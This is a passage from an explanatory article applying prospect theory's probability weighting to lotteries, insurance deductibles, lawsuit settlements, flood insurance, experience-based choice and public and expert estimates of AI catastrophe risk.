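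Enjoyment cannot fully explain why people play the lottery, though. *Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries* (2014) compares enjoyment with desperation, the idea that people in financial trouble see the lottery as their only way out. Lottery sales rose with poverty, while sales of cinema tickets, another cheap entertainment, did not. Californians in a survey were about equally split between playing for fun and playing for money, and poorer people were more likely to treat tickets as an investment. Desperation is close to Friedman and Savage's explanation, since a person who needs a large sum to escape hardship has little use for a small one.

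Mistaken beliefs probably matter too. In a national survey, Lockwood and colleagues found that people with poor numeracy and statistical reasoning spent considerably more on lotteries, while spending fell only modestly as income rose. The first version of the study, *The Optimal Design of State-Run Lotteries* (2021), attributed 43% of lottery spending to such biases. Researchers cannot distinguish false beliefs about the odds from overweighting in sales records, and poor numeracy could contribute to both.

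### Insurance

Deductibles offer a better test, because the stakes are modest and the probabilities are not tiny. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most customers of a home insurer chose low deductibles and paid much more for the extra cover than its expected value. Customers with a $500 deductible paid about $715 a year, when they could have had a $1,000 deductible for about $615. About 5% of them made a claim in a year, so they paid about $100 to avoid an expected loss of about $25 (5% of the additional $500).

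Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain these choices. Sydnor found that a standard utility curve would have to bend so sharply to produce them that the same household would refuse very attractive bets at larger stakes, which is implausible.

Overweighting helps explain why a household would pay $100 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $500, but it isn't enough either. By the 1992 formulas, that chance is as bad as a sure loss of about $41. To pay $100, the household would have to treat the 5% chance as if it were about 24%.

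The missing amount may come from loss aversion, which had no effect in the four cells. A household may see its premium as a regular bill, like rent, and only an unexpected repair as a loss. In that case the repair counts 2.25 times as much as the premium, and the most the household will pay, y, is given by

y^0.88 = 2.25 × 0.111 × 500^0.88

This comes to a little over $100, almost exactly what Sydnor's customers paid. The match is partly luck, but it means that choosing a low deductible is not clear evidence of overweighting. Whether it is depends on what people count as a loss, which the theory does not specify in advance.

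Economists have also estimated the weights from deductible choices at a large American seller of home and car insurance. On average, households behaved as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8% and a 5% chance were 11%, and they also showed modest ordinary risk aversion. The 11% figure matches the 1992 weight for a 5% chance of loss. But an insurance policy does not state the customer's chance of making a claim, so the households may have overestimated the chance instead of overweighting it, and either would lead to the same choices.

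Laboratory experiments can remove this ambiguity by stating the probabilities, but their results pose problems for the theory. In *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021) gave 117 students in Rotterdam €25 each, from which they paid any losses. In one part, the students chose between a riskier and a less risky set of losses, at probabilities from 10% to 90%. They were mostly risk averse below 60% and clearly risk seeking above it, although the result at 10% was inconclusive. This matches the loss half of the fourfold pattern, in single choices with real money.

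In the other part, the same students decided whether to insure, though the experimenters did not use the word. In one choice they could pay €1.40 to reduce a 10% chance of losing €17.50 to 2%. The remaining 2% reflected the risk that the insurer would fail to pay, and the price equalled the expected benefit. The students insured more often against likely losses, with each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of a loss raising the likelihood of insuring by about four points. People who overweight unlikely losses and underweight likely ones should instead insure mostly against the unlikely ones. The students who had shown the loss half of the pattern in the first part also insured more often as losses became more likely.

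The prediction assumes that people correctly combine the two random draws involved in the imperfect insurance, and some people may not have. But Lambregts and colleagues cite older experiments that found the same result with perfectly reliable insurance, so this can't be the full explanation. They conclude that risk attitudes measured with gambles may not carry over well to other decisions. People might, for example, think of insurance as something to buy when a loss is likely enough to worry about.

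### Lawsuits

A lawsuit has all four cells in one place, since what the plaintiff may gain, the defendant may lose. Suppose a plaintiff claims $1 million, the court will award all of it or nothing, both sides agree on the odds, and a trial costs nothing. The 1992 formulas then give the following limits for a settlement:

| Chance that the plaintiff wins | Expected award | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays |
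|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $950,000 | $770,000 | $830,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $83,000 |

With the strong claim, the plaintiff is afraid of losing a nearly certain award, and the defendant is tempted to gamble on paying nothing. They can settle anywhere between $770,000 and $830,000, so the defendant pays at least $120,000 less than the claim is worth. With the weak claim, the plaintiff holds something like a lottery ticket, and the defendant wants something like insurance. The defendant would pay well over the expected $50,000, but the plaintiff wants even more, so they go to trial.

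Legal costs can close this $17,000 gap. If a trial would cost each side $20,000, and each side's limit simply shifts by that amount, the plaintiff will accept about $80,000 and the defendant will pay up to about $103,000. Going to trial would cost the defendant $70,000 on average, so a defendant who faces many such claims would pay more by settling in that range than by going to trial.

Kahneman applies the pattern to lawsuits in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and reaches much the same conclusions, that plaintiffs with strong cases settle for too little and plaintiffs with frivolous cases get more than the odds justify. He imagines that New York City faces 200 frivolous suits a year, each with a 5% chance of costing it $1 million, and can settle each one for $100,000. Settling them all costs $20 million, while fighting them all costs about $10 million. He advises treating the suits as a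 single policy, because the risk that frightens a defendant in one case largely averages out over 200. He does not discuss the possibility that a plaintiff's appetite for a long shot will prevent a settlement. By the formulas, the city would pay at most $83,000 per case without the threat of legal costs, which would push it to $100,000.

These results also assume that the plaintiff sees an award as a gain. Someone who lost $1 million in an accident may instead see it as getting their own money back. For them, a trial with a 95% chance of success carries a 5% chance of staying $1 million out of pocket. By the formulas, this is as bad as a sure loss of $83,000, so the plaintiff will accept no less than about $917,000. The defendant still offers at most $830,000, so the strong claim no longer settles if legal costs are ignored. With the weak claim, the plaintiff's minimum rises from $100,000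 to about $170,000. The plaintiff is still cautious with a strong claim and bold with a weak one, but the prediction that strong claims settle for low amounts depends on the plaintiff's reference point, which nobody can observe.

Experiments support the basic pattern when plaintiffs see the outcomes as gains and defendants see them as losses. In 1996 the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski had participants read about a lawsuit from the plaintiff's or the defendant's side and choose between a settlement and a trial with similar expected values. Those on the plaintiff's side were more willing to settle. In 2000 Chris Guthrie extended this to claims with very little chance of success and found that plaintiffs favoured the trial while defendants favoured the settlement. These were single choices, so careless answers cannot explain the reversal. However, the case descriptions gave participants the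 odds, whereas real litigants have to estimate them and tend to be optimistic about their own side.

Records of real trials are harder to interpret. In 2008 Randall Kiser, Martin Asher and Blakeley McShane compared the outcomes of 2,054 civil cases in California with the last offers each side had rejected. About 61% of the plaintiffs would have done at least as well by accepting the defendant's offer, and their mistake cost them $43,000 on average. Only 24% of the defendants made the same mistake, but it cost them an average of $1.1 million. We would expect these results if plaintiffs were taking long shots and defendants were gambling to avoid a loss. But a defendant who sensibly refuses to pay $500,000 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $5 million will also lose badly in about one trial out of twenty. We therefore can't judge from the results alone whether going to trial was a bad gamble, because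 we don't know the odds each side faced. The comparison also leaves out cases that settled.

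## Small chances of catastrophe, including from AI

Most disasters have well below a 5% chance of happening in any one year, which is below the range where Tversky and Kahneman trusted their weighting formula. If people overweight these chances, they should pay more than the expected loss for protection. If they ignore them, which Tversky and Kahneman also thought possible, they should pay nothing. Experiments have found both responses, sometimes among participants in the same experiment.

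### Insurance against rare losses

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected 4 cents, so the average described neither group. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, which suggests that people didn't bid nothing only because 4 cents was too little to bother about. The split also lasted through 50 rounds.

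The same split appeared with large sums and very small probabilities in an experiment by Schade and colleagues (2012), *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*. Many people would pay nothing for protection, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. People's worry explained their payments much better than their estimates of how likely the loss was. Making the vague probability 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on what they would pay. Under the 1992 formula, the weight would have grown more than 100-fold if people had taken the increase at face value.

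Low probability may not be what deters people from buying insurance, though. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2008), in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, held the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant and found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses, as the fourfold pattern predicts. The Rotterdam students, by contrast, insured more often against likely losses.

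Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners what they would pay to insure against a €60,000 flood at nine different probabilities. Fifty-nine would not pay at any probability. Of the other 982, about 80% would pay something even when the chance was 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss was €6. This is only weak evidence against the neglect of small chances, because they chose from 16 amounts and one option to stay uninsured, so a random answer would nearly always count as willingness to pay. Almost half of the 982 were willing, at least once, to pay more to insure against a less likely flood than a more likely one.

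Demand for real flood insurance fits the theory less well. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, studied high-risk flood zones in 20 American coastal states, where premiums averaged two-thirds of homeowners' expected payouts. More than 40% of the homeowners had no flood insurance, and Wagner estimated that only about half would pay as much as their expected payout, whereas people who overweighted the risk would pay more.

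More recently, Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA* that insurance fails to cover 70% of expected flood losses on single-family homes in the contiguous United States. Among homes for which full cover would cost no more than the average annual loss, they found that 88% had too little. Some of these owners had already reached the federal programme's limit of $250,000, and others may have been short of cash, so neglect of the risk doesn't explain all of the 88%.

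Many homeowners may think that a flood is less likely than it is. Wagner found that credit constraints and the hope of a public bail-out seemed to matter less than errors such as underestimating the risk. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found less underinsurance in places where more people expected global warming to harm them personally. However, Rahim (2025) reports in *Climate deniers shun flood insurance, Federal Reserve economists say* that insurance and climate experts dispute the link. Disregarding the risk of a flood contradicts the 1992 formula if the homeowner accepts that the chance is 1%, but not if they believe that the river will never reach the house.

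### Odds learned from experience

People who live beside a river learn about floods mainly by watching the river. If the chance of a flood is 1% a year, about three-quarters of houses will go 30 years without one, and their owners may reasonably feel safe.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied this kind of learning with 100 students in Israel. In one problem, the students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, with points worth real money. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click showed one outcome drawn from that option. They could click as often as they liked before making their one real choice. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. The students who sampled were also less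 likely to choose a long shot at a gain. Among them, 20% preferred a 10% chance of winning 32 points to a sure 3, compared with 48% of those who read the odds.

The samples were small, with a median of 15 draws across both buttons, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error could therefore explain the result. A student who has never seen the big loss doesn't know there is a 10% chance of it, and so can't be underweighting that chance. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains.

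Both explanations seem to be partly right. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between reading and sampling, but some of it remained when there was practically no sampling error. The review also found signs that people weight probabilities differently after sampling when they choose between a risky option and a safe one, the kind of choice that defines the four attitudes.

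Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, found that a very bad outcome sticks in the memory even when it is rare, but not enough to restore caution. Their participants chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the experiment, and saw the results of both options after each choice. In the second half of the experiment, they still took the gamble 79% of the time. People underweighted the rare extreme loss only somewhat less than they underweighted rare outcomes that were not extreme.

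Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents can read that it causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000, whereas a doctor may have given it for years without seeing a case, so the parents may fear the vaccine more even if both know the figure. Something similar could happen with AI, since a person who has used a chatbot every day without harm can draw on that experience, while a person who reads an expert survey has only a description of the risk. Experience is bound to mislead people about the risk of human extinction, because nobody can have lived through one, whether the risk is large or small.

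### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

An experimenter can state the odds of a gamble, but people can only estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe, and their estimates are of different things. The figures below for AI researchers and for the audience at a Harvard event come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The Metaculus forecast comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and the estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

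| Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, over two years later | nearly the same question, with the word "unimpeded" added | mean 50.5% before the event |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% from all causes, about 3 points of it from AI |
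| Dario Amodei | something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, so its answers can't be used to infer what the public thinks. Disempowerment counts as a catastrophe in the first two rows but not in the third, and Amodei's wording could cover disasters that most people would survive. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that instead asked experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity.

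*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists are unreliable in detail. This one gives the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. This could explain part of the disagreement, if learning the arguments makes people worry. But people who already worry may also be more likely to read the arguments.

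The effect of overweighting is small compared with this disagreement. The 1992 formula gives a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 11%, roughly double. But 5% is at least 500 times LeCun's estimate. Even if the formula held at 0.01%, it would give a weight of 0.17%, so the two weights would still differ by a factor of more than 60. When one person wants to stop AI development and another does not, the reason is more likely to be different beliefs about the risk, or about what would be lost by stopping, than overweighting.

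The 11% is doubtful here because Tversky and Kahneman thought that people weight uncertain events differently from stated odds, and that the weights may depend on the subject. In experiments by Chip Heath and Tversky, for instance, people preferred betting on events in their own field of expertise to betting on games of chance they thought equally likely, even though the odds in their field were vaguer. An AI researcher and a layperson who both say 5% may therefore give it different weights.

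### Which loss people see

To someone who finds the present acceptable, slowing AI looks like insurance. It brings a fairly certain loss, such as slower growth, and reduces the chance of a disaster. By the 1992 formulas, a person who sees a 5% chance of losing everything would give up as much as 8% of what they have to remove the risk. The formulas describe choices about imaginary losses of a few hundred dollars, so for the end of civilization, only the direction of the prediction (that people would give up more than the expected loss) deserves any trust.

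A person who sees a loss already under way faces a different choice. Suppose a government expects a rival to overtake it, and its losses are scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is complete defeat. If it holds back, it loses 80 for certain. If it races ahead and neglects safety, it has an 85% chance of losing 100 and a 15% chance of losing nothing. Racing is worse on average, with an expected loss of 85. But under prospect theory's formulas, racing is only as bad as a sure loss of 69, which is better than losing 80, so the theory predicts that the government will race.

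Disease can have the same effect. A patient with a fatal illness may see a slowdown as certain death and a risky technology as the only chance of survival, while a healthy person may see the same cure as a gain that can wait. As in lawsuits, the prediction depends on the reference point a person adopts.

*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that industry leaders who put the risk at around 10–25% have still kept building AI. They might do so because they fear losing to a rival, hope for profit, or sincerely believe their own company will be more careful than the next. None of these reasons requires them to distort probabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If fear of defeat makes restraint look like a sure loss, an agreement that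 bound every rival would remove that loss. But a government that weighted every probability correctly would also find restraint easier if its rivals were bound.

All of this is deduced from the theory. In the surveys above, people estimated how likely a catastrophe is, but their estimates cannot show how they weight that chance. To test this directly, researchers would tell people the probability and ask what they would give up to reduce it. They would describe the slowdown to some people as a cost and to others as a defeat.

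### When the chance is not small

The fourfold pattern predicts caution about a loss only while its probability is below about 25%. The top of Amodei's range is about 25%, and the Harvard audience's average is well above that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts above 95%, is one of the best-known advocates of a halt to AI development, even though the pattern seems to imply that the most worried people should be the most willing to gamble.

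There is no contradiction, because being risk seeking only means preferring the gamble to a sure loss equal to its expected value. By the formulas, someone who puts the chance of losing everything at 50% would give up about 41% of what is at stake to be safe. That is less than the expected loss, but about five times as much as someone who puts the chance at 5% would give up. If a slowdown means giving up 2% of what is at stake and removes the whole risk, both should accept it. The prediction of gambling matters only when the sure loss is nearly as bad as the disaster, as in the government's race.

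### Describing people and advising them

Prospect theory only describes how people choose, so it does not provide a standard for how much they should worry. Suppose a person believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% and, because of overweighting, acts as if it were 4%. This person still worries too little if a better estimate is 10%. If a better estimate is 0.01%, the person worries far too much, mostly because of the mistaken belief rather than the overweighting. Neglecting a danger is not necessarily a mistake either, since some dangers are remote enough to ignore.

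Research on floods can support advice as well as describe behavior. Wagner calculates that compulsory insurance in high-risk zones would make people better off, provided that demand is low because of errors such as underestimating the risk. This calculation relies on years of insurance claims, which show roughly what floods cost. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, so advice has to rest on arguments about how one might happen and what prevention would cost.

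The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the danger as reason enough for a halt. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* pairs LeCun's very low estimate with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". A halt would give up a great deal to prevent an unlikely event if LeCun is right. But if the chance is as high as Bengio thinks, carrying on is reckless even for someone who weights every probability accurately.

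Even if people agreed on the probability, they could still disagree about how much to pay to reduce it. The losses from New York City's 200 lawsuits would average out, but extinction can happen only once and no later gains can make up for it, so paying more than the expected loss to prevent it is not obviously a mistake. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats this tradeoff as a separate problem from estimating the probability, and examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for faster growth.
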